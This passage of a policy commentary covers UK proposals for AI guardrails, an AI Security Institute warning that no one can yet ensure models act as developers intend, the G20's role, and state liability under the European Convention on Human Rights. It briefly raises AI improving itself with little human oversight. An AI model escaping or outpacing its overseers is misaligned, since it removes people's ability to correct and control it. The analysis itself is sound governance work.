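Burnham's main worry is that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. This would happen largely inside companies, at a stage that the Council of Europe's convention and the AI Act mostly exempt, so a compact that covered only products on the market would not cover it.

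*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the leaders of the government's AI Security Institute warned Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

If they are right, no developer can guarantee the first guardrail today. Governments could treat it as an aim, which would change little, or as a condition that companies must meet before building a more capable system, which would stop development until researchers found a way to meet it. The other guardrails are easier to carry out because they require only disclosure and access. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may show whether Britain intends the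 first guardrail as an aim or a condition.

None of the four guardrails mentions human rights, but the letter may matter most under human rights law. In *Öneryıldız*, the rubbish tip case, an earlier expert warning weighed heavily against the Turkish authorities. Britain, like Turkey, is bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. It hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters and now has a written warning from its own experts. After a disaster, its lawyers would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. They could still dispute what the government should have done, because the institute does not claim to know how to make AI safe, whereas the Istanbul experts had known how to make the tip safe.

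The G20 is a sensible place to start, since its members include the United States, China and the EU. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so a compact would be soft law unless governments later turned it into a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a milder statement in Paris in 2025.

For now, Burnham is asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Britain could go further without waiting for the G20 by requiring its own developers to report incidents and admit independent experts. That law would give negotiators a model. Britain could also ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it signed in September 2024. The convention needs ratification by three member states to take effect.
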